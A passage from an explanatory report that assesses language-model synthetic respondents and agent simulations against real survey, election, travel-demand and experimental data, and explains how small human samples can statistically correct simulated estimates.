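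The simulation did better on the average attitude over time. The researchers fitted the rules to one week of each movement and tested them on another. The correlation with the real trend was 0.72 for MeToo (against 0.48 for the best rules without a language model), 0.76 for *Roe* (against 0.73) and 0.61 for Black Lives Matter (against 0.45). These are the best of five versions, chosen after scoring, and by the time of the study any language model had read a great deal about MeToo. The replay can show that adding language model agents to simple rules improves the fit to a known event, but not that the simulation would have predicted the public's reaction.

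Zhang and colleagues also tested a model on months after its stated cutoff. They simulated 300 manufacturing firms whose managers answered the monthly survey behind the US purchasing managers' index, where a figure above 50 means that manufacturing is growing. The table covers the 32 months from November 2023, just after the cutoff, to June 2026.

| Method | Average error (index points) | Direction of change correct |
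|---|---|---|
| Simulated firms | 0.892 | 58.6% |
| Repeating last month's figure | 0.894 | makes no call |
| Market consensus | 0.922 | 51.7% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the margin over the other methods to the simulated survey. The margin over the no-change prediction is 0.002 points, a skill score of about 0.002. The direction figures are consistent with 17 and 15 correct calls out of 29, and coin flips would get 17 or more right about 23% of the time. The simulation therefore did about as well as predicting no change, at least by this measure.

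Their simulated consumer confidence index beat twelve statistical baselines over the 75 months to March 2026, but the model's stated training cutoff is also March 2026, so it may have read every figure. Over the next three months the index still had the lowest average error, 2.74 against 3.53 for the strongest baseline. Testing on months after the cutoff is the right approach, but three months are too few to be conclusive. The stated cutoff is doubtful because the model is GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. If the real cutoff was earlier, some of the 75 months also count as a fair test.

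### Fourteen Senate races

Forecasting an event before it happens ensures that the model cannot have read the outcome. Morris, Leff and Enns did this in a Verasight report on the American elections of November 2026. They started from a population frame, a table of 21 million kinds of people with an estimate of how common each is, which they had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party loyalty. They drew 1,000 personas from it in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races, and GPT-6 Sol gave the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote and later compared them with the polling averages from the same day.

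| | Synthetic forecasts | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error left after removing the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The margin is the gap between the two parties' candidates, so a forecast of a 2-point Democratic lead is 4 points off if the Democrat wins by 6. The third row is the square root of the difference between the squared error and the squared lean. By this measure, the synthetic forecasts were also slightly worse at predicting differences between states, but much of their disadvantage came from the lean.

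Polls also understated Democratic support, by an average of 3.4 points across 88 contests, according to Stevenson (2026) in *How polls, forecasts got Mississippi Senate race so wrong*. The synthetic forecasts understated it even more.

Verasight also compared the personas with group results from the CNN Voter Poll. The personas got the direction of most differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the differences too small, whereas Smith reports exaggerated differences in Pew's test. The errors were largest among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A frame fitted to the 2024 result probably contains the least information about these people, much as a transport model's base year contains little information about new residents. A forecast that repeated each state's 2024 vote would be a useful extra baseline for measuring how much the language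 model added to the frame.

These results call for caution. Verasight has a commercial interest in them because it sells surveys of real people, and after the election it advertised that national polls using its data had come within about 2 points of the House vote. The returns were preliminary, taken two days after the vote while counting continued, and the Mississippi race was not settled until 11 November. With only fourteen races, a single one that the synthetic forecast missed by 20 points and the polls got exactly right would account for the whole gap between 8.3 and 6.4. But the forecasts were made before the vote, which is not true of the outcomes tested in most favourable studies of synthetic samples, and elections should suit the method because so much has been written about them.

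### "Polling Without People"

Political scientists Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) tried a different design for the same elections in *Polling Without People*. They gave their personas biographies and memories of major events, and gave some of them recent news. Each persona then decided in stages whether to vote and for whom, following a psychological account of how people answer surveys. The researchers ran the simulation for one week and turned the answers into national and district estimates for the House of Representatives.

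Personas with only demographic facts leaned less towards Democrats than the fuller ones, which put Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues list a leftward bias among the unsolved problems, but it looks smaller when the simulation is compared with the outcome. Democrats were on track to win the national vote by about 14 points, according to *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026), so the simulated lead was nearly 5 points too high and the polling average more than 5 points too low.

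This doesn't show that the personas were as good as polls, because it is a single national figure with substantial uncertainty, and an estimate with a large leftward bias will look accurate in a year when the polls err to the right. Verasight's personas leaned towards Republicans and these leaned towards Democrats, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the design, and a researcher could not have known that direction before the vote.

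The companies that sell synthetic respondents could settle some of this by publishing their own frozen forecasts. As of early December 2026, none appears to have done so for these races in a form that outsiders can score.

### When the world or the model changes

Testing a model on events after its training cutoff prevents leakage, but the model's knowledge is then out of date. GPT-4.1's training data ends in June 2024, when Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate for president, so a researcher has to tell the agents that Kamala Harris replaced him. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates answers that were right at the cutoff and have since become wrong from answers that were never right. The same distinction would help in testing simulated opinions. If agents match a 2024 survey better than a 2026 one, their picture of the public is probably outdated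 rather than wrong from the start, and giving them recent news may correct it.

News also leaks information, however, because it includes polls. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) ran an informal test two weeks before the midterms, asking ten chatbots who would win the Senate. When they could read polls and betting markets, all ten chose the Democrats, who went on to win 56 of the 100 seats. Without the polls, six of the ten chose the Republicans. A simulation that reads the news may therefore be repeating what people told pollsters. *ai polls are fake polls* objects more generally that a synthetic sample collects no new data.

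Human polls can pick up late changes, though not always well. In the six Senate races that the Cook Political Report had rated as toss-ups, the final New York Times/Siena polls missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points, while Emerson's missed by 7.15 in the four it polled (Stevenson, 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*).

Providers also replace their models, so a company's agents may answer differently after an update, as happened to the ChatGPT ratings that changed within three months. Transport modellers decide when to change their own parameters, but a company that uses a provider's model does not control these updates. The new model may be better in general but worse at this task, so the company has to repeat its calibration and tests.

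The old tests may not be usable on a new model. It usually has a later cutoff, so its training text may include outcomes that were still in the future for the old model. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* recommends checking each new version for exposure to every period that researchers reuse. Predicting the 2026 Senate races was a true forecast for GPT-6 Sol, but it will be a backcast for a model trained in 2027. A company that relies on synthetic samples needs to keep asking real people new questions, or to use a model with downloadable weights that nobody can change without its knowledge.

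## Do simulated people react to a change as real people do?

A planner deciding on a bus fare needs to know how many passengers would stop riding if the fare rose. Agents that exactly match today's ridership, or correctly forecast next year's at the present fare, may still get this wrong. Transport modellers therefore run sensitivity tests, in which they change prices or travel times in the model and compare the size of the response with records of real changes.

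### Elasticities and realism tests

Modellers express the response as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in travel for each 1% change in cost. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M2.1 Variable Demand Modelling* gives the formula

e = (ln V₁ − ln V₀) / (ln C₁ − ln C₀),

where V is the amount of travel and C the cost, before (0) and after (1) the change. If fuel costs rise by 10% and car trips fall by 2%, the elasticity is ln 0.98 / ln 1.10, or −0.212. A value of 0 means that people do not react at all.

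The car-and-bus example shows what an elasticity can reveal. In one version each dollar lowered an option's score by 0.2, in the other by 0.05, and a constant brought the bus share to exactly 30% in both. If the $2 fare rises by 10%, the bus share falls to 29.2% in the first version and 29.8% in the second. The elasticities are −0.30 and −0.07. British evidence puts the elasticity for bus fares between −0.35 and −0.9, so the first version reacts a little too weakly and the second hardly reacts at all, although both fitted the survey perfectly. (A full model would react more strongly, because people could also travel elsewhere or stay at home.)

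The Department requires checks like this, which it calls realism tests, because a model that fits base-year travel well may still predict poorly how demand responds to costs. The analyst raises fuel costs or fares by 10% or 20% in the base-year model, lets congestion and demand settle, and calculates the elasticity. The May 2024 edition gives these ranges.

| What changes | What the analyst measures | Accepted elasticity |
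|---|---|---|
| Car fuel cost | Kilometres driven | −0.15 to −0.35 |
| All public transport fares | Trips | −0.2 to −0.9 |
| Bus fares | Trips | −0.35 to −0.9 |
| Rail fares | Trips | −0.7 to −1.5 |
| London Underground fares | Trips | −0.2 to −0.6 |
| Car journey time | Car trips | No stronger than −0.75 |

The ranges are based on 2,023 estimates of responses to prices, from 204 British studies published between 1968 and 2020, and a smaller set of estimates for travel time. They are wide because they extend one standard deviation either side of the average. For a 20% rise in fuel costs, the accepted fall in driving ranges from 2.7% to 6.2%.

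Passing is limited evidence that a model responds realistically, because a pass is partly the result of calibration. When a model fails, the Department tells the analyst to adjust its parameters until the response is acceptable, but analysts have to justify sensitivities more than about 25% away from typical values. If a model still behaves implausibly and nothing about the area explains it, the Department says not to use it to appraise a scheme. A similar check revealed the fault in the Almere model in which people with fewer cars travelled more by car.

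A researcher could run the bus-fare test on language model agents by raising the fare in every prompt and repeating the simulation, but the change would be hard to detect. With 1,000 agents who each choose the bus with a probability of 30%, the share choosing the bus would typically differ by about 2 percentage points between two runs at the same fare, while the fall to detect is 0.8 points. Making the fall twice its standard error would require about 24,000 agents per run, unless the agents gave probabilities instead of single choices.

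The researcher also has to decide how long the agents have had to adjust. The accepted elasticities are long-run figures, because people take years to change jobs, homes and cars. On trips under 20 miles, about 59% of the response to a price change appears within a year and the full response takes about six years. An agent told only that the fare has gone up could be describing what it would do the next day or several years later.

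### What an hour is worth

The value of time is how much people would pay to save an hour of travel. In a choice model, it is the time coefficient divided by the cost coefficient. If the time coefficient is 0.04 per minute and the cost coefficient is 0.2 per dollar, a minute is worth $0.20 and an hour $12. If the cost coefficient is 0.05 instead, an hour is worth $48, which would be another warning that the second version is wrong. Planners use the value of time to predict who will pay a toll and to put a price on the time a new road saves.

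Researchers can recover such values from a language model by having it make many choices, fitting the logit formula to them and dividing one coefficient by another. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) does this with 240 choices. In *Valuing Time in Silicon*, Yan, Liu and Yin (2025) applied the approach to travel. They took their options from a 2001 study in which people ranked 13 versions of the same drive that differed in price, travel time and whether there were trucks on the road. GPT-4o ranked the options 60 times for every combination of trip purpose, income, sex, age and education.

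At the original prices, GPT-4o valued an hour at $7.92 on average, a good match for the human figures of $6.02 to $10.56, adjusted for inflation. However, the human study had been in print for more than twenty years, so the model's training data may have included its results.

Income had too little effect on how the agents valued their time. Agents earning $50 an hour valued an hour at $8.77, only 30% more than the $6.74 of agents earning $15. The elasticity of the value of time with respect to income was below 0.3 in all the tests, and Yan and colleagues report that it is significantly higher among real travellers. The lowest-paid agents valued an hour at 45% of their wage, compared with 14% to 26% in the human study. A planner who simulated a toll road with these agents would probably underestimate how many low-paid drivers the toll would push onto other roads.

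Yan and colleagues then raised the prices and left the travel times unchanged. The table shows what their fitted equations imply for one profile, a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is driving on business.

| Average price of saving an hour, across the options | Value of an hour implied by GPT-4o's rankings |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (original prices) | $8.00 |
| $9.70 | $10.90 |
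| $19.40 | $20.10 |
| $29.10 | $27.50 |
| $38.80 | $34.10 |
| $48.50 | $43.00 |

GPT-4o's value of time rose roughly in line with the prices of the options. Yan and colleagues count this as a human trait, because people's answers in such surveys also rise with the prices on offer. When all prices rose fivefold, from the second row to the last, GPT-4o's value of time rose about fourfold. An agent that ranked the 13 options in the same order at every price level would show a rise of exactly fivefold, because its fitted cost coefficient would fall to a fifth. GPT-4o's rankings therefore changed little, and a simulated toll could rise a long way before many such agents left the road. It is unclear how much of this is a fault, since Yan and colleagues do not compare the size of the shift with that among people.

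Market researchers have had similar trouble with prices. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) describes a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's willingness to pay for storage and memory was 64% to 90% of the human figure. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports earlier findings that willingness-to-pay estimates from untuned GPT models were often inaccurate or had the wrong sign, as if customers would pay to have less of a feature. After further training on people's choices within the same product category, the estimates had the right sign and roughly the right size. These were old models, and stronger ones may do better.

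### Tests of direction

Other travel studies have mostly checked whether agents react in the right direction. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), adding an inferior toll road led more simulated travellers to choose the original toll road. People show the same "decoy" effect in experiments. The standard logit formula cannot produce it, because in that formula a new option takes travellers from every existing one, so the result counts in favour of language model agents. However, marketing textbooks have described decoys for decades, so the model may have learned the effect from its training text. Checking the direction also doesn't test whether the size of the shift is realistic.

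*Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (2026) gave agents ten kinds of profile and a choice between routes that differed in reliability. Risk-averse agents chose the more reliable route 73% of the time. The paper finds the choices consistent with cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk. But an agent that chooses cautiously after being given a cautious profile is mainly following its prompt.

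A better design tests the same real people under several conditions. In *An Agentic Approach for Active Data Collection, Travel Behavior Modeling*, Ahmadi, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked 92 student commuters how they would travel in five kinds of weather. Cycling was particularly sensitive to bad weather, and public transport use rose substantially in snow. The best language model working from text alone predicted 69.9% of the choices correctly without any training on the survey, compared with 69.6% for a random forest, a conventional statistical method, fitted to the survey.

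That is impressive for an untrained model, but accuracy per choice is the wrong way to measure reactions to a change. Suppose 70 of 100 commuters travel the same way in sunshine and snow, and the other 30 switch from bicycle to bus. A model that predicts everyone's usual choice would be 70% accurate in the snow but miss the entire shift. In this study, information about travel habits improved the models' predictions most consistently, but it would also help a model that predicts no change. A fairer test would compare the predicted fall in cycling with the reported fall.

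### Predicting the results of experiments

Social scientists have far more measured reactions to work with than transport planners do, because they run randomised experiments. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, circulated in 2024 and published in revised form in *Nature* in 2026) is the largest favourable test of simulations on such experiments. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample would respond to each version of the material, and the researchers took the difference between the simulated averages as the predicted effect. In the 2024 version, the predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 across 476 effects, and the predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

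The results of some experiments may have been in GPT-4's training data. Hewitt and colleagues therefore separately examined experiments whose results had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff, and the correlation remained high. This is much better evidence than the reproduction of classic experiments, about half of which the Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced.

The predictions were also systematically too large, by about a factor of two in the *Nature* version according to Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology. He adds that the predictions were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples, whereas Pew's twins did especially badly on Republicans' opinions. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

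The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, but still comparable to that of expert forecasters. Megastudies are closer to the task of choosing among twenty reminders for the same patients. When researchers pool 70 studies on different subjects, part of the correlation can come from distinguishing experiments with large effects from those with small ones, which doesn't help to choose between two similar messages.

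Cui and colleagues (2025) repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 as the participants and recovered 76% of the main effects, according to the review of related work in *The AI interviewer*, a study of automated interviews. They also found distorted effect sizes and recommended using such simulations to complement human participants. The same review cites a study of 276 field experiments in economics, which measure what people do outside a survey. Its predictions were about 78% accurate.

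### Nearly perfect correlation, doubled effects

Suppose researchers test four messages and measure how far each moves support for a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented.

| Message | Real effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 |
| B | +3 | +5 |
| C | +6 | +14 |
| D | +12 | +26 |

The correlation is 0.99, and the predictions rank the messages perfectly. But the best-fit line of predicted effects against real ones has a slope of exactly 2, so the prediction rises by two points for each extra point of real effect. Correlation doesn't reveal this because multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number leaves it unchanged.

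The mistake matters whenever a decision depends on the size of the effect. If a message is worth its cost only when it moves support by at least 10 points, C and D both look worthwhile from the predictions, but only D is. The same problem arises when researchers use a simulation to plan an experiment. If the simulation predicts an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, they need about 400 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting it. If the real effect is 0.1, they need about 1,600, so the planned study would probably miss it.

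The simulation predicts that message A raises support, when the message actually lowers it. Halving all the predictions would bring C to +7 and D to +13, close to the true effects, but the prediction for A would still be positive. This small error barely affects the correlation across the four messages, even though a campaign that sent out message A would lose support.

A useful report therefore gives the slope and the number of sign errors beside the correlation, and specifies which variable was regressed on which. In this example, regressing the real effects on the predicted ones gives a slope of 0.49. A reader who assumed the reverse regression would conclude that the simulation understates effects. With only a few experiments, the correlation is also uncertain, as it was for Park and colleagues' agents.

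### Why interactions are harder than main effects

A main effect is the average effect of a treatment over everyone in the experiment. An interaction is the difference between the treatment's effects in two groups or under two conditions. In Cui and colleagues' test, GPT-4 recovered only 47% of the interactions. Wang and colleagues also list interactions among the patterns that large studies have found harder to reproduce.

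Suppose a reminder raises the share of patients who collect a prescription by 10 percentage points among people under 50 and by 2 points among an equal number of older people. The main effect is the average, 6 points, and the interaction is the difference, 8 points. A simulation in which the reminder adds 6 points for everyone reproduces the main effect exactly but has no interaction. Language models are often unreliable about differences between groups, so simulations that use them can make this error.

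Agents that exaggerate effects more in some groups than in others can reverse an interaction. If the real effects are 4 points for younger people and 2 for older people, and the agents double the younger group's effect and multiply the older group's by five, the simulated effects are 8 and 10. Both have the right sign, but the pharmacy would send its reminders to the wrong age group.

Some of the failures may be due to the original experiments. With four groups of equal size, the standard error of an interaction is twice that of a main effect, so an experiment needs four times as many people to measure it equally precisely. Published interactions are therefore less reliable, and when agents fail to reproduce one, the agents' result may be the correct one. Repeating the human experiment with a larger sample would show which result is right.

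### Changes that nobody has observed

Policy questions often concern changes that have no precedent. Li and colleagues simulated the closure of a bus route near Beijing while the route was still running, so they had no real reactions to compare with the simulated ones. An unbuilt railway has no passengers to observe. One objection to validating models against past data is therefore that a good match doesn't show much about how accurate the model is in the cases where planners most need it.

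The objection applies equally to equations and experts, so it is no reason to prefer them to agents. It does make it important to know why a model predicts a particular response. Agents have no single fare coefficient to compare with other evidence, so a planner can judge their response only by testing it on many changes.

Defenders of simulation can reply that natural experiments (changes that researchers did not arrange, such as a metro strike, a new toll or a jump in fuel prices) have often shown how people react to changes of the same kind. Baltimore's 2003 fare increase could have been used as a test. A researcher could give agents the conditions before the increase, apply the new fares, and compare the predicted fall in boardings with the observed one. An event after the model's training cutoff would be a better test, because the model could not have seen the outcome in its training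 data.

Researchers can also test a simulation on kinds of change that they did not use to design it. They might adjust the prompts until the agents respond correctly to past changes in fares, then test them on changes in journey time. Similarly, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, trained open models on it, and tested them on studies that the models had not seen. The strongest model's predictions were 36% better aligned with the distributions of human answers than those of the model it started from. Training on one set of experiments can therefore improve predictions for others, but a closer match to the answers in each condition does not guarantee the right difference between conditions.

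Such tests need a simple rule to compare the agents with. For fuel prices, the rule can be the average British elasticity of −0.25, which predicts that a 10% rise will cut driving by 2.4%. If the agents don't predict the effects of held-out price changes more accurately than this rule, they add nothing to it for this purpose, even if they give lifelike reasons for driving less.

Tests on past changes are most informative about new changes of similar size and kind. Agents that respond correctly to a 10% fare rise may still respond wrongly to free buses, just as the rigidity of GPT-4o's rankings did not show until Yan and colleagues multiplied the prices. Planners can reduce this problem by testing on the largest past changes available, but some schemes will always go further than those changes.

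The British government is cautious here even about conventional agent-based models. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2024) introduced guidance on using them to explore policy options at the very early stage of a business case. Because UK experience with them was limited, the department did not approve them for the economic case, where officials weigh a scheme's costs against its benefits.

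## Can a small human sample correct a simulated one?

A small human sample can remove the bias from a simulated average or treatment effect if real people and the simulation answer the same question. The corrected estimate is about as trustworthy as an ordinary survey. It is more precise than the human answers alone only if the simulation predicts individuals well, and in most tests so far the gain in precision has been a few per cent.

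### Trusting a simulation or correcting it

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Jessica Hullman and three colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a simulation matched people's answers to some questions and then trust it on related ones. In statistical calibration, they collect some real answers to the new question, pair them with simulated ones and use the differences to correct the estimate. Unlike calibration in transport modelling, this adjusts only the estimate, not the model.

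Most of the evidence for synthetic samples and digital twins comes from heuristic validation. This kind of validation can mislead even when the simulation is accurate on average, because errors in different groups can cancel, as in the earlier example of urban and rural residents. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model labelled items with 90% accuracy. When the researchers used its labels in a regression, the result was biased by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

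A researcher who replaces people with a model has to assume that its errors are unrelated to whatever the study compares. Checking this assumption requires the human answers that the model was meant to replace. Hullman and colleagues therefore accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas but not for confirming them.

### How the correction works

The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. For an average, the estimate is

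(average of N simulated answers) + (average of real answer − simulated answer, over n paired people).

Suppose a city wants to know how many residents support a road toll (the numbers are invented). It asks 100 randomly chosen residents, and a language model predicts the answers of those 100 and of 10,000 others chosen the same way. The table shows the 100 residents who have both a real and a predicted answer.

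| | Model predicts yes | Model predicts no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident says yes | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Resident says no | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The model predicts that 84% of the other 10,000 support the toll. Among the paired residents, it overestimates support by 30 points, so the corrected estimate is 84 − 30 = 54%.

The estimate is valid however biased the model is, because the correction subtracts the bias that the model adds to the simulated average. "Valid" means that over many repetitions the estimates centre on the true value and the confidence intervals contain it as often as they should, though any single estimate can still be wrong.

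In this example, however, the city would have done better to ignore the model. The 100 real answers alone give 50% with a standard error of 5.0 points, while the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.8. The gaps between real and simulated answers vary more from person to person than the real answers do. Later versions of the method therefore give the simulation a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

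(average real answer) + λ × (simulated average for the N others − simulated average for the n paired people).

A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. The best weight here is about 0.25, which gives 50 + 0.25 × (84 − 80) = 51%, with a standard error of 4.9. The model predicted slightly more support among the other residents than among the 100, so the estimate rises slightly.

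### Why the saving depends on predicting individuals

With the best weight, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) falls by the fraction

ρ² / (1 + n/N),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. With unlimited simulated answers, the fall is ρ². The correlation in the toll example is 0.2, so the variance falls by at most 4%.

| Correlation across people | Real people needed to match a survey of 1,000 |
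|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 |
| 0.2 | 960 |
| 0.3 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

The formula does not include the simulation's bias. Of the three simulators of ten people described earlier, C rated most people a point too high, but with its correlation of 0.97, a sample of about 60 people would give an estimate as precise as 1,000 people would without the simulation. B had a perfect distribution but a correlation of 0, so it would not reduce the number of people needed. Shuffling a simulation's answers among people also removes the benefit, because it destroys the correlation.

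Peng and colleagues' digital twins, with an average correlation of about 0.20, would save roughly 4% of the human sample. Park and colleagues' interview agents would save 31% on personality questions, where the correlation was 0.56, but only 1% on economic games, where it was 0.11. The 31% saving also applies only to people who have already given a two-hour interview.

Hullman and colleagues give people's unpredictability as one reason why the gains so far have been modest. Participants' choices in those games correlated at only 0.44 with their own choices two weeks later. If both rounds were equally noisy, even a twin that predicted everyone's usual choice exactly would correlate with either round at √0.44, or 0.66, and would cut the variance by 44%.

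Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, propose planning studies around this trade-off. Human subjects serve as the standard, simulated answers add whatever information they contain, and the researcher chooses the mix by comparing costs. They measure the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of real people who alone would give the same precision. In their study of moral dilemmas, 10,000 human decisions and 100,000 simulated ones together gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35, and even unlimited simulated answers would raise the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

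### Twelve experiments rebuilt from Twin-2K-500

Wang and colleagues tested whether digital twins could reduce the number of human answers needed in this way. They rebuilt 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each comparing two conditions, and used the twins' published answers, which GPT-4.1-mini generated. For a treatment effect, the correlation within each condition is the relevant one. The table shows six of the 12 experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

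| Experiment | Effect among people | Effect among twins | Correlation within conditions | Largest possible fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit described as 98% or as 500 lives | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 | 6.7% |
| Policy scenario and its ideological mirror image | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Selling price or buying price | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 | 0.5% |
| Choice framed as a loss or a gain | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 0.0% |
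| Earlier spending mentioned or not | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 | 0.0% |
| High or low number mentioned first | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 | 0.0% |

Ten of the 12 correlations were below 0.10, and the median was 0.028. The twins came close to the human effect in the loss-or-gain experiment, but using them there could not have reduced the number of human participants needed. They were most useful in the experiment in the first row, even though the effect they simulated was slightly in the wrong direction.

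Wang and colleagues then asked whether simulated answers could make up for the missing 100 people when a study planned for 1,000 recruits only 900. The simulated answers would have to reduce the variance by 10%, which no number of them can do unless the correlation exceeds √0.10, or 0.316. At a correlation of 0.4, about 1,500 simulated answers would be enough, but at 0.32 it would take about 37,500. The highest of the 12 correlations was 0.260, and none of the 500 repetitions for any experiment made up a 10% shortfall.

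In a smaller design, with 114 of the 128 planned people, the data sometimes made the method look likely to work. For the experiment with the strongest correlation, this happened in 17.8% of repetitions, probably by chance, because a correlation estimated from 114 people is typically off by about 0.09. In those repetitions, the variance fell by only 2.9% on average, equivalent to adding about three of the 14 missing people.

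### An easier test: what partisans think of each other

A person's survey history may contain little information about how they judge a gamble, so Wang and colleagues chose a second case in which the persona includes the most relevant fact. In a 2020 study by Samantha Moore-Berg and colleagues, 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties on warmth and humanity and guessed how the other side would rate them. Each side overestimated the other's hostility by 24 to 38 points on the four measures that Wang and colleagues rebuilt.

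They simulated these respondents with an older and a newer model from each of three families. They also simulated 1,387 Democrats and Republicans from Twin-2K-500, who had never answered the questions, to test whether a correction learned from one group works for another. A negative figure in the last two columns of the table means that the simulated answers made the estimate less precise.

| Model | Average error in the original sample (points) | Correlation across people | Fall in variance for the new group, weight set from all the human data | Fall in variance for the new group, weight estimated from 115 people |
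|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.8 | 0.190 | 4.1% | −1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3 | 0.222 | 6.0% | −7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4 | 0.017 | 0.4% | −18.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 69.4 | 0.111 | 2.2% | −308.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.0 | 0.195 | 5.6% | −13.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.8 | 0.187 | 6.9% | −17.5% |

The newer model in every family had a smaller average error. The correlation rose for GPT and Llama but fell slightly for Qwen. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.8 had almost the same correlation, although one was nearly three times as far from the human averages. Since a correction can remove the average error, the two would reduce the number of respondents needed within a single population by about the same amount. More detailed descriptions of people did not reliably help either. A written summary of each person improved GPT-5.4's raw estimates for the new group but worsened Qwen3.8's.

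Newer models may predict individuals better, but they would need a correlation of about 0.45, twice the highest in the table, to cut the required number of human answers by a fifth.

When the correction is applied to the new group, any error in the weight is multiplied by the difference between the model's predictions for the two groups. If the predictions differ by 20 points and the weight is off by 0.3, the estimate shifts by 6 points. When Wang and colleagues estimated the weight from 115 people, the result was less precise with each of the six models than with the human answers alone.

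With the weight fixed at 1, the corrections seemed to work better. GPT-5.4's estimates for the new group started 26.5 points from the original human results. They came within 14.5 points after a correction based on 25 human answers and within 3.7 after one based on 500. Llama 4 Scout's error never fell below 29 points. With 500 human answers, the remaining error is mostly the difference between a model's predictions for the two groups, which more answers from the original group can't remove.

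However, these figures measure the distance from the original group's answers, because nobody had asked the new group. A researcher who reported the original results again would have scored zero, the best possible result. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether the corrected estimates are accurate for the new group.

### Where should 1,000 human answers go?

A researcher with some human answers could also use them to train the model. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, compared the options on two questions from Pew's panel and a US diet survey, which asks what people ate in the past 24 hours. They simulated answers in four ways: from demographic facts, from personas based on earlier answers, with a model fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the same survey, and with a model fine-tuned on other surveys. Their four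 models, which included GPT-4o mini, were small.

Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. With 100 human answers and a tuned weight on the simulated ones, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. That weight averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so most of the information came from the 100 people, whose answers alone would have given an unbiased estimate. Effective sample size is therefore a fairer measure of the simulation's contribution. It rose by 1% to 7% on average and by 14% in the best case, but fell by about a third or more when the weight was fixed at 1.

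They then divided 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning and correction. The error was smallest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. Using more for fine-tuning gave more precise estimates, but with more bias and more uncertainty about the gain. Answers used for fine-tuning can't also be used for correction, for the same reason that transport modellers keep some traffic counts out of calibration.

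Correcting a simulated average does not correct the individual answers. Simulated daily energy intake was off by an average of 815 to 1,418 kilocalories per person, when the average intake was 1,766. Krsteski and colleagues also applied the overall correction to seven groups in the diet survey, and the error fell for six of them but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. A researcher who needs results for women has to pair real and simulated answers from women.

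### When is the correction worth its cost?

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example with a budget of $5,000, where a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs one cent. The package recommends 970 people and predictions for 7,500 others, which cuts the variance of a treatment effect almost in half compared with 1,000 people alone. But the data are artificial, with correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.8 between human and simulated answers. At a correlation of 0.2, a similar budget would pay for 992 people and 3,000 simulated answers, which would estimate an average about as precisely as 1,023 people. That gain is worth about $115, which would not cover an afternoon of a statistician's time.

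The method makes more financial sense when human answers are expensive. Saving 4% of 1,000 answers is worth $200 at $5 each and $8,000 at $200 each, a possible price for interviewing surgeons. It also makes more sense when the researcher already has detailed records on many people and the question is close to those records, so that the correlation is high. A small pilot can estimate the correlation before the researcher commits the full budget, though an estimate from 100 people will typically be off by about 0.1.

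Hullman and colleagues argue that a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the bias reliably would often be just as happy to use those answers alone. They see a stronger case for correcting simulated answers in areas such as health, where precision is especially important and budgets are limited. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Hullman puts the largest gains in demonstrations of this correction at about 15%.

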